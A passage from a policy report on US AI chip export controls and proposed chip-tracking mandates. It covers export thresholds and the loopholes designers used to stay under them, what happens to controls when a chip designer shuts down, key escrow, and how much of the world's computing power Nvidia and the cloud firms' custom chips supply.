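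Some evidence suggests that foreign governments dislike these measures. China questioned Nvidia after members of Congress proposed the tracking rules, and in July 2026 it denounced the decision to put the three chip bills into the NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). However, the bills aim to restrict China, and the other two bills would hurt it more directly than tracking would. The reaction of buyers in the Gulf or South-East Asia would be better evidence, because they can choose between suppliers.

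Those buyers do not yet have a good alternative. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind American designers in quality and scale. China also had too few chips to meet its own demand, so every chip Huawei sold to a data centre in Malaysia would have left one fewer for Chinese developers. Lost sales will become a more serious threat if Chinese production grows enough to supply both domestic and foreign buyers.

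Buyers' reactions also depend on the type of control. A buyer who would reject a chip with an off-switch may not mind an annual visit from an auditor, especially since large cloud customers already accept audits for other reasons. Nvidia evidently thinks it can require monitoring for some foreign customers without losing too many of them.

Supporters also argue that tracking could increase sales. The May 2025 bill described chip security as a way to allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend such changes. Firms that sell chip-tracking services similarly argue that governments could approve more exports if they had assurance about where chips go. This is plausible for a country such as Malaysia, which wants American chips but has been used by smugglers as a route to China.

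But the bill does not guarantee extra exports. It would make installing a control mandatory, while Commerce would only have to report on possible changes. A designer deciding whether to support the bill would not have the advance commitment to a reward that CNAS wanted the government to make.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location verification only makes sense while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this concern might not last. By then the White House had relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips, though its AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Washington was allowing Nvidia's H200 into China case by case, while Congress prepared to bar the newer Blackwell chips.

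### Who would gain

Tracking firms would gain most obviously from a mandate, because it would create customers for them. Auditors and companies that sell security components would also gain. Their claims about the benefits of tracking therefore deserve the same caution as the SIA's claims about the costs.

Nvidia earns the same amount from a chip whether the buyer keeps it or sends it to a smuggler. If smugglers took 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and each chip sold for \$30,000, those chips brought in \$13.5 billion. Nvidia might lose some of those sales if tracking worked, although it could have sold many of the chips to other customers when supplies were short.

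Nvidia might still benefit from a mandate, because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more chips. If a tracking system cost \$5 million to develop and certify, that would be \$5 per chip for a company that sells a million chips abroad, but \$1,000 per chip for a start-up that sells 5,000. A mandate could therefore protect the leading designer from new competitors and make the market more concentrated, which would be bad for competition but would make chips easier to oversee.

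The choice of options in the later versions reduces this effect, since a start-up with a few foreign customers could pay for audits instead. It also helps large American cloud firms, which could satisfy Commerce with periodic attestations if they showed that they kept secure control of their chips from installation to disposal. A foreign cloud firm could use this option only if an American company kept control of the chips or Commerce judged the firm reliable.

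With custom chips, the owner would again be vouching for its own hardware. That may be enough to address smuggling, because a company such as Google has little reason to smuggle its own chips. It would be much less convincing as evidence of how Google was using them.

### Would the law cover a new designer's chip?

A new company's chip would not have Nvidia's keys or work with Nvidia's verification service, but the law could still cover it. The bill applies to chips in certain categories of the US export rules, mainly the one numbered 3A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mostly on its total processing performance, or TPP:

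$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}.$$

The rules count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is

$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800.$$

It can do about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Multiplying by the number of bits therefore stops a designer from raising or lowering a chip's score just by choosing a different number size.

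BIS adopted its current form of the test in October 2023. It also considers performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For a chip that its maker designs or markets for data centres, the thresholds are:

| TPP | Performance density | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Yes |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more | Yes |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more | Yes |
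| Below 1,600 | Any | No |

The density test makes it harder to avoid the rule by selling several small chips instead of one big one. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia could divide it into nine equal chips, each would score about 1,760 and have the same density, so the rule would still cover them. Ten chips would score about 1,580 each and fall outside the rule, but connecting so many small chips would lose some of their performance.

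The rule applies to a chip regardless of who designed it. If a start-up made a data-centre chip that did 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the chip would score exactly 4,800 and the rule would cover it from the first export. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's GPUs are subject to the same test. Even if new companies replaced every leading designer, Congress would not have to amend the law.

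Even if the law covered the start-up's chip, the start-up would still have to add a key and firmware to it or arrange for audits for the control to work.

A score based on arithmetic speed can also miss changes in what makes a chip useful. The H200 does the same number of operations per second as the H100, so it has the same TPP, but it has more and faster memory and runs large models better. BIS has since taken memory into account for some decisions. In January 2026 it began to review exports to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but Blackwell's B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is over the TPP limit.

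### What an export rule misses

The biggest gap is that the June amendment applies none of its requirements to chips in the United States. An American company could train a model on 100,000 GPUs in Texas without installing any controls, and custom chips that a cloud firm keeps in its domestic data centres would also be exempt. This exemption makes sense for a law against smuggling, but the Chip Security Act could not verify a limit on training unless Congress extended it to American developers.

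The requirement also leaves a gap for chips already abroad. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries, so an owner who keeps existing chips where they are would not have to add a control. The amendment also exempts foundries unless they design the chips they make, though Commerce could ask manufacturers for information to help maintain the department's record of exported chips.

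Designers can also build chips that fall just below a threshold. BIS's first rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links on its H100 and sold the result in China as the H800. BIS removed the condition about links a year later. Nvidia then made the H20, which does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a score of 2,368, just below the threshold of 2,400. Its density of about 2.9 is also just below the threshold of 3.2.

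By TPP, it takes nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The gap is much smaller for running models, because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can produce text, and the H20's memory can deliver about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with about 3,350 for the usual version of the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials can respond to a chip like this only after the designer has made it, and a mandate tied to the export categories would not have covered the chips already sold.

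The June amendment creates another gap by excluding chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, so coverage no longer depends on performance alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is high enough for the export rule to cover it. The tracking requirement would not cover it, even though some buyers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk to train AI.

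Finally, the US can't require controls on every chip made abroad. Its export rules can reach some foreign products that depend on American technology, but it can't make a Chinese designer that uses a Chinese foundry add a control to chips for Chinese customers. To account for this, the June amendment would require Commerce to compare foreign chips with American ones each year. Commerce could waive the chip-control requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days before issuing a waiver.

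The waiver would protect American designers from the loss of customers that opponents predict. It would also let the government stop requiring controls on other chips if enough buyers switched to chips without them.

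## What happened to discontinued AI chips

A built-in control can also lapse because the chip's designer stops supporting the chip. Suppose a start-up closed after selling 50,000 chips that needed an operating licence. Someone would still have to renew the licences and fix the firmware, and whoever bought the start-up's assets might not want to do either. If many designers fail, sceptics of built-in controls could reasonably expect many chips to be left without support.

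So far, few customers have been left with discontinued AI chips, mainly because most of the chips that failed did so before many customers had bought one. The way companies have ended is more worrying, because in some recent deals a large firm took on the engineers and left the old chips with someone else.

### Intel's false starts

Intel bought Nervana, a California start-up, in 2016 for a reported \$400 million, and launched Nervana chips for training and inference in November 2019. A month later it paid \$2 billion for a competitor, Habana Labs of Israel. In January 2020 Intel dropped the Nervana training chip but promised to fill existing orders for the inference chip. Nervana's co-founder Naveen Rao left and started an AI software company.

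Habana's Gaudi chips reached customers, but sales were slow. Intel hoped to sell \$500 million worth in 2024 but admitted that October that it would miss the target. At the launch price of \$125,000 for eight Gaudi 3 chips, the target amounted to 32,000 chips, or nearly twice as many of the cheaper Gaudi 2.

Intel was also developing GPUs, including Ponte Vecchio. The Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory contains 63,744 of these chips. Intel cancelled the planned successor, Rialto Bridge, in early 2023 and put its hopes in Falcon Shores, according to *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (Meyer, 2025).

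ServeTheHome's *Intel Falcon Shores GPU Not Coming to Market in an AI Hit* traces Falcon Shores to 2021, when Intel planned to combine a CPU and a GPU in one product and add optical links. Intel later dropped the CPU. In January 2025 its interim co-chief executive, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, announced that Falcon Shores would be only an internal test chip and that Intel would work towards a complete rack-sized system based on its successor, Jaguar Shores. She said Intel had learned from Gaudi that "it's not enough to just deliver the silicon". Meyer adds that Intel had already admitted its software was hard to use.

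These cancellations left regulators little to worry about. No customer has a Falcon Shores chip. Aurora has many discontinued chips, but they are in a US government laboratory and their designer is still in business. The main harm would have been wasted work, because a control built for Falcon Shores would have had to be adapted to another chip before it covered any customers.

### Start-ups that larger firms absorbed

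Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, raised about \$700 million and reached a valuation of \$2.8 billion in 2020. Its revenue in 2022 was only \$2.7 million. Graphcore had launched a four-chip machine at about \$32,000, and at that price its 2022 revenue would equal sales of about 330 chips. In 2023 it stopped selling to China because of US export rules. SoftBank, the Japanese group that controls the chip designer Arm, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an undisclosed price, reportedly around \$600 million. Graphcore kept its name and became a SoftBank subsidiary.

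Groq was doing much better when it stopped being an independent chip designer. Investors valued it at \$6.9 billion in September 2025. That December, Nvidia licensed its inference technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Groq announced that the licence was non-exclusive and that the company would stay independent under a new chief executive. *Nvidia Licenses Groq's Inference Tech, Hires Leadership* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) explains that the companies did not disclose the price and that the usual figure of \$20 billion comes from a CNBC report. Most of Groq's staff moved to Nvidia, according to ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* (2026).

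Nvidia launched a chip based on Groq's designs, the Groq 3 LPU, three months later. It put the rack-mounted version into full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Groq was left with its data centres and software (Dina, 2026, *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). It has become a cloud company with 13 data centres and 57 megawatts of capacity, and it uses Nvidia's racks of 256 Groq 3 chips, so it is now a customer for chips based on its own technology (Deutscher, 2026, *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*). Some of its former engineers are suing the board, which they accuse of keeping billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

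In June 2025 AMD hired the engineers of Untether AI, a Toronto company that then stopped supplying and supporting its chips. On 6 August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas, another Toronto company, which was founded in 2023 and had raised \$219 million, according to 권 (2026) in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*. AMD did not disclose the price. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own CPUs and GPUs. Nichols (2026) notes in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* that some of Taalas's founders had worked at AMD.

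Taalas builds a single AI model into the circuits of each chip. The company says these chips can produce answers thousands of times faster than a GPU, but a chip can't switch to a different model. Oversight of such a chip could be unusually simple because the designer could record which model it put into each chip, and the owner could not later use the chip to train a new one.

### Dojo, Tachyum and Tenstorrent

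Tesla designed its Dojo chips to train driving software in its own data centres. Elon Musk said in 2023 that the company would spend more than \$1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. In August 2025 Tesla disbanded the team, after about 20 members had left for the start-up DensityAI. Musk called the planned second generation "an evolutionary dead end" because Tesla's other chips could do the work. Five months later he restarted the project. ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) reports that Tesla's November 2026 plans include a third-generation training chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* says the chip is meant for use in space.

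Tachyum never had a working chip. In 2018 it announced Prodigy, a processor that was supposed to outperform those of Nvidia, AMD and Intel while using much less power. It planned to start selling Prodigy in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tachyum, developer of heavily-delayed universal Prodigy processor, voluntarily files for bankruptcy*. Sedlák writes in *Slovenská senzace, která měla položit Nvidii a Intel, krachuje* that outsiders only ever saw documents and a prototype on reprogrammable chips. The company had announced a large investment, but the investor did not deliver the money.

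Tachyum's Slovak subsidiary filed for bankruptcy on 22 October 2026, according to the court decision quoted in ta3's *Veľké ambície, tvrdý pád* (2026). Its liabilities exceeded its assets by €17.6 million at the end of 2025. The parent company, in the Cayman Islands, is under court supervision, and an administrator will sell its assets. Tachyum had open-sourced its architecture that summer, according to Sedlák's *Slováci uvolňují stále nevydaný a prý revoluční čip Tachyum zdarma*, so some of the design work may outlast the company.

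Tenstorrent held takeover talks with Intel and Qualcomm in 2026 and looked likely to join a larger firm, as Groq and Taalas had, but no sale followed. *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a report that a deal with Qualcomm would value the company at \$8 billion to \$10 billion. In October, Tenstorrent raised \$1.5 billion at a valuation of \$6.2 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Keller, said it had chosen to raise money instead of selling, according to *Tenstorrent raises \$1.5B at \$6.2B valuation after takeover talks* (Dina, 2026).

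| Project | What happened | Money | Main reason | Chips left with users | Staff and designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervana (Intel) | Training chip dropped, January 2020 | About \$400 million purchase | Intel preferred Habana's chips | Probably few | Founder left; Intel kept the designs |
| Falcon Shores (Intel) | Cut to a test chip, January 2025 | Not disclosed | Late, and customers wanted whole systems | None | Stayed at Intel for Jaguar Shores |
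| Graphcore | Sold to SoftBank, July 2024 | About \$700 million raised | Very low sales | Probably thousands at most | Went to SoftBank with the company |
| Dojo (Tesla) | Stopped August 2025, restarted January 2026 | Over \$1 billion planned | Overlap with Tesla's other chips | None outside Tesla | About 20 staff joined a start-up |
| Groq | Technology licensed to Nvidia, December 2025 | About \$20 billion | Nvidia wanted an inference chip | Mostly in Groq's own cloud | Most staff joined Nvidia |
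| Taalas | Sale to AMD agreed, August 2026 | \$219 million raised | AMD wanted an inference chip | Probably few | Going to AMD with the company |
| Tachyum | Bankrupt, October 2026 | €17.6 million negative equity | No finished chip and no money | None | Assets for sale |

### Why they ended and what they left behind

Peak speed does not explain these outcomes well. Groq and Taalas both had very fast chips but ended up supplying technology to companies that already had far more customers. Keller describes a May 2026 demonstration of DeepSeek's models running on Tenstorrent's servers as a turning point for the company. It showed buyers that the hardware could run software they wanted.

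Software and customers don't explain every case, though. Tesla was Dojo's only intended customer and wrote its own software. Falcon Shores was late as well as incomplete, and Tachyum's main problem was that it had no product to sell.

Orphaned chips' dependence on software limits the danger they pose. When a designer closes, nobody updates the programs that prepare new AI models to run on its chips, so the chips become less useful even if they still work perfectly. A government that badly wanted computing power could pay programmers to update the software, but it would need a lot of the same chip to make the effort worthwhile.

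Few failed projects have left as many as 10,000 chips, the low end of what a frontier training run may need. At its 2022 rate of sales, Graphcore would have taken about 30 years to sell that many. The Aurora supercomputer, with 63,744 chips, is the exception, but its location is already known, so it doesn't need a location check. Smugglers may have taken about seven times as many chips into China in 2024 and 2025 as Aurora contains. Most of the known cases involve Nvidia, which is in no danger of closing.

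Counting chips can also exaggerate what a leftover stock could do. Each of Groq's first-generation chips had only 230 megabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, needs 70 gigabytes, so just holding it takes

$$\frac{70{,}000}{230} \approx 304 \text{ chips}.$$

A few dozen of these chips on the second-hand market would matter much less than a few dozen H100s, which each have 80 gigabytes of memory.

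Designs have usually gone to large firms, while engineers have moved both to and from them. Ross helped to create Google's TPU before founding Groq, and former leaders of Tenstorrent helped to launch Taalas. A regulator should therefore expect a steady supply of new chip companies, most of which will sell few chips or join a larger company before selling many, so it is reasonable to wait until a new chip sells in quantity before requiring an expensive control. But a start-up could grow quickly and then fail after selling enough chips to matter for oversight.

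### What a designer's exit would do to a control

None of the companies in the table sold AI chips that needed an operating licence, so the effects of a designer's exit on such chips have to be inferred from the proposals. Untether is the closest comparison, because its customers kept their chips but lost their supplier.

A designer's work on a control would continue for as long as the chips were in use:

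| The designer's job | What would happen if nobody took over |
|---|---|
| Sign firmware updates | Chips would keep their last version, with any flaws |
| Certify chips' identities | Existing certificates would work until they expired, but new chips could not get one |
| Publish reference values and a list of revoked chips | Saved copies would still work, but nobody would add newly compromised chips |
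| Issue operating licences, if the designer has this role | Chips would stop or slow down when their current licences ran out |

Attestation would probably keep working longest, because a regulator that had saved the designer's public certificates and reference values could continue checking old chips for years. Timing checks should also keep working if the regulator ran the servers and already had the chips' public keys.

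Licences could also remain available if a regulator signed them, as Petrie proposes, because the regulator could keep sending them out after the company's servers closed.

A regulator can't sign firmware without the designer's key. CNAS wants a chip to run only if its firmware is up to date, but after the designer's exit the last version would always count as up to date. If researchers then found a serious flaw in the licence check, the regulator could either keep licensing chips with a broken control or shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

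Licences create the same dilemma if nobody is left to sign them. Chips either stop working because they need a renewed licence, or keep running without one and escape that form of oversight. If the chips stopped working, an owner with 10,000 of them, bought at \$30,000 each, would lose the use of \$300 million of equipment.

Longer licences would only change who bears the risk. If each licence adds 60 days of running time and the owner always renews with 30 days left, the chip always has between 30 and 90 days of running time left. If the designer disappeared, the government would have at least 30 days to find another signer, but a thief could use a stolen chip for up to 90 days. Doubling all these periods would give the government at least 60 days and the thief up to 180.

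Thirty days might be enough if officials had some warning. e15's *Kauza čipu Tachyum graduje* reported that Tachyum was already facing forced liquidation in June 2026, four months before the bankruptcy filing. But an ordinary sale of a bankrupt company's assets could easily take longer than a month, and a regulator would be under great pressure if hospitals or banks were about to lose their computers.

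A final firmware update that removed the licence check would be the easiest way to relieve that pressure. An administrator selling a bankrupt designer's stock might prefer this too, because unlocked chips would probably raise more for creditors. But owners would have no reason to accept a new control afterwards.

If a customer considering a start-up's chips believed that the company had a one-in-five chance of closing while the chips were still useful, a licence requirement would add a one-in-five risk that the chips would be shut down. Nvidia's customers would worry much less about this. The requirement could therefore make it harder for new chip designers to compete, unless the government guaranteed that licences would continue.

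### Escrow and transfer to a buyer

Key escrow would provide some protection if a chip designer closed. The designer would deposit a copy of its firmware-signing key with a trusted third party, which would release it to an approved successor after the closure. The successor would normally need the original key, because designers usually fix the matching public key in the chip's hardware. The designer could instead build in a way to replace the key, but only before the chips left the factory.

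Unlike the Clipper chip's escrowed keys, a signing key only approves firmware and does not by itself reveal anyone's data. But a thief could use it to approve firmware that lacks the control.

Splitting the key would reduce this danger. In a three-of-five scheme, for example, each of five organisations holds one share. Any three can reconstruct the key together, but two shares reveal nothing about it. If each organisation has an independent 5% chance of losing its share over the life of the chips, the chance that at least three do so and the key is lost is

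$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}(0.05)^i(0.95)^{5-i} \approx 0.12\%.$$

If each share also has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves get at least three is the same. One organisation holding the whole key would have a 5% chance of each. Real risks are not fully independent, because one government might pressure several organisations in the same country. Having holders in different countries would reduce this risk, though they might take longer to agree to release the key.

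A successor with the key would still need the source code, test equipment and people who understood the chip. Groq, for example, still exists and presumably holds the keys to its older chips, but most of the staff who could repair their firmware now work for Nvidia. An escrow deposit should therefore include the code and documents for each release, and an outside engineer should occasionally try to produce working firmware from them.

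How a company is sold may matter as much as who buys it. SoftBank bought all of Graphcore, so it could keep the keys, designs and remaining engineers together, and AMD should be able to do the same with Taalas. A licence combined with job offers, as in Nvidia's deal with Groq, doesn't by itself oblige the larger company to support old chips. AMD's deal with Untether brought the engineers to AMD but left customers without support. A law requiring chip controls could also require any company that takes over a designer's technology or most of its engineers to maintain the controls on chips already sold.

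In a bankruptcy there may be no such company. The administrator's main duty is to creditors, so the keys could go to the highest bidder, even if that is a foreign firm the government does not trust. Tachyum's parent and its Slovak company are in different countries, so more than one court might have jurisdiction. A government would be in a stronger position if it had made the escrow arrangement a condition of selling the chips.

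Somebody would also have to pay for the maintenance. Five engineers at \$400,000 a year each would cost \$10 million over five years. If each designer had to set the money aside in advance, this would burden start-ups most, as other compliance costs do, so a shared fund would be fairer. A charge of \$10 on each of a million chips a year, whoever designed them, could fund one new five-year team every year.

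Licensing a design to several companies might also reduce the damage from one company's exit. Tenstorrent licenses its AI and CPU designs to firms that build their own chips, including Samsung and LG. If those firms sign their own firmware, their chips would not lose support just because Tenstorrent closed or changed hands. The regulator would have to track more keys, but fewer chips would depend on each one.

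## Cloud firms' own chips and new entrants

Successful chips matter more to a regulator than discontinued ones, because each designer that wins a large share of the world's computing power adds another company whose chips controls must cover. Nvidia still supplies about two-thirds of that power, and Google supplies more than half of the rest. Google and Amazon design their chips mainly for their own data centres, so the growth of custom chips affects both the number of designers and who could check the hardware.

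### Measuring computing power

Counting chips would be misleading, since one may do ten times as much work as another. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and other evidence, converts them into H100-equivalents:

$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{the chip's peak 8-bit speed}}{\text{the H100's peak 8-bit speed}}.$$

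Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A million H20s, which Nvidia made for China, count as only 150,000.

The measure works best for training. It leaves out memory, so it understates how well the H20 runs models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced a separate index for running models that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

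Most chip companies don't publish their sales, so estimates can be far off. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90% confidence range is about twice the bottom. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The estimates for Amazon are the least reliable. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published a figure.

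The data also leave out gaming GPUs and chips from several designers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chips probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it bases this partly on limited research into each company.

### How far the market has moved from Nvidia

The table gives each designer's share of the computing power sold. The figures are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, using the lower figure for Amazon. Data for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which measures sales in the same unit.

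| Designer | Share of 2024 sales | Share of 2025 sales | Share of all sales to end of 2025 | Total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65% | 65% | 67% | 13.6 million |
| Google | 14% | 21% | 18% | 3.8 million |
| AMD | 11% | 5% | 6% | 1.2 million |
| Amazon | 6% | 5% | 5% | 1.1 million |
| Huawei | 4% | 4% | 3% | 0.7 million |
| Cambricon | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.04 million |

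Nvidia's share hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. Google gained share, but AMD lost almost as much. The data cover only Nvidia in early 2022, add Google in late 2022, and add the other designers in 2024. Much of the drop in Nvidia's share from its early 2022 figure of 100% therefore comes from the added coverage.

The errors don't change Nvidia's estimated cumulative share much. It would rise to about 68% if Huang's figures replaced the estimates for Hopper and Blackwell, and it would be about 64% if Amazon had made 2.5 million Trainium2s.

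A standard way to measure concentration is the effective number of suppliers,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is each supplier's share. Two suppliers with half the market each would give $N = 2$. The AI chip market had an effective number of 2.2 in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025, so it became very slightly more concentrated even as custom chips spread.

A control on Nvidia's, Google's and AMD's chips would therefore cover about 91% of the computing power in the table, and adding Amazon's would bring it to 96%. If the designers missing from the table had 10% of the world total, those four companies would still have about 87%. These are shares of chips already sold, and a new control would take effect only as owners replaced those chips. But the shares support the claim that a few engineering programmes could cover most of the market.

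Google has grown quickly in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, the chip company that helps design and supply TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. They were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice as many as in the second quarter. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If the total kept to that trend, it would have been about

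$$4.5 \text{ million} \times 2.5^{0.75} \approx 9 \text{ million}$$

H100-equivalents in the third quarter, and Broadcom's TPUs would have been 22% of it, the same as Google's share at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's accounts suggest that Google may have gained a little more than that. In August 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of \$96.2 billion, including \$89 billion from data centres (Semafor, *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand*, 2026). If four-fifths of the data-centre revenue came from GPUs at \$43,000 each, the estimated 2025 price of a B300, Nvidia sold about 1.7 million of them, or 4.2 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly twice what Broadcom shipped for Google a little later, compared with three times Google's total at the end of 2025. This is weak evidence of a shift, because Nvidia's prices and products may have changed since 2025.

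### Why Google and Amazon design their own

Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about \$12,000 for an Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, or about \$5,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with \$17,000 for a B300. Amazon pays about \$4,000 for its Trainium2, or \$6,000 per H100-equivalent. These figures leave out networking equipment and the salaries of the cloud firms' own designers, and a chip's actual speed may differ from its rated speed. Still, a company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips can save billions of dollars by designing its own.

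Custom chips from these two companies are therefore unlikely to disappear as Graphcore's nearly did. Google can fund a new generation of chips without first finding outside customers, and it can write the software itself. It introduced its second-generation TPU in 2017 and is now on its eighth. Broadcom began production shipments of the eighth-generation inference chip, the TPU 8i, in the three months to 2 August 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

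Epoch AI understands that Google also switches TPU production quickly from one generation to the next, with little overlap between successive chips of the same type, whereas Nvidia usually takes several quarters to move between GPUs. If Google put a new control into both its training and inference chips, nearly all new TPUs would soon have it, but new chips would lose it just as quickly if Google dropped it from a later generation.

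Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Its successor, Trainium3, became generally available in December 2025. The main user is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In November 2026, クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* reported that Google and Amazon were both expanding the supply of their chips.

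### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Other large firms have followed with less success so far. Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in 2023 and has put some into service, but has published little about how many. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, who study hardware disclosure, cite a 2026 news report that Anthropic was in talks to use Microsoft's chips.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most of them are older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If Meta had 300,000 chips, each a tenth as fast as an H100, they would add only 30,000 H100-equivalents to a world total of 20 million.

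OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, could become important sooner. Broadcom started shipping it in mid-2026 and expects OpenAI to deploy enough of the chips in 2027 to use 1.3 gigawatts of power. CRN reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors Jalapeno runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU. Broadcom helps to make the chip, so his comparison to investors deserves some caution, but the shipments suggest that OpenAI is serious about using it.

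| Chip | Outside design partners | Most recent volume or date | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom, MediaTek | About 800,000 from Broadcom in the third quarter of 2026 | Google, Anthropic |
| Amazon Trainium | Marvell, Alchip | 1.4 million Trainium2s by February 2026 | Anthropic, Amazon |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands by March 2026, mostly low-powered | Meta |
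| Microsoft Maia | Not disclosed in the figures above | In service, with no published total | Microsoft |
| OpenAI Jalapeno | Broadcom | First shipments in mid-2026, with 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 | OpenAI |

### The companies that help design them

Broadcom works on three of these five chips. For the TPU, Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, shipments for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all increasing in September 2026.

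Regulators could therefore get information about custom chips from an outside supplier. Even if Google never sells a TPU to anyone else, Broadcom has invoices and delivery records from selling them to Google. A government could ask for those records without any change to the chip. They would show how many chips each customer received, but not what the customer did with them.

Broadcom might also make it cheaper to build in a control. If Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed on one security circuit, the same Broadcom engineers could put it into all three companies' chips. Each customer would presumably still keep its own firmware and keys. The three companies might find it hard to agree, because they compete with each other.

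A design partner's influence can be small, as it is at Amazon. Epoch AI describes Marvell and Alchip as supporting Annapurna Labs on Trainium, and the two companies reportedly earn much less from it than Broadcom does from the TPU. Amazon could probably replace either of them more easily than Google could replace Broadcom. Google has reduced its dependence on Broadcom by bringing in MediaTek, so a register that relied on Broadcom's records would already miss some TPUs.

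These partners are becoming more important. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was \$16.7 billion in the quarter to August 2026, and about \$12 billion of that (73%) came from custom accelerators. CRN reports that Broadcom expects its annual AI revenue to double to \$115 billion in 2027 and double again in 2028. If that happened and Nvidia grew more slowly, the market would move away from Nvidia faster than in 2025.

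### When a company vouches for its own chips

If OpenAI trains a model on Nvidia GPUs rented from Microsoft, a regulator could compare evidence from three companies. Nvidia can vouch for the chips, Microsoft knows how many OpenAI rented and for how long, and OpenAI knows what it did with them. If Anthropic uses Trainium in Amazon's data centres, the regulator has evidence from only two companies, because Amazon both designs and operates the chips. If Google DeepMind trains a model on TPUs, all the evidence comes from Google, which designs the chips, operates them and trains the model.

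An attestation from a Google TPU, which is a signed report describing the chip's firmware, would mean little to a regulator who suspected Google of breaking a rule, because Google controls both the signing keys and the firmware. A meter inside the chip has the same weakness. The law could require an independent body to certify each chip's identity and approve its firmware, but Google would still design the chips.

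How much computing power is in this position? Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
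| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

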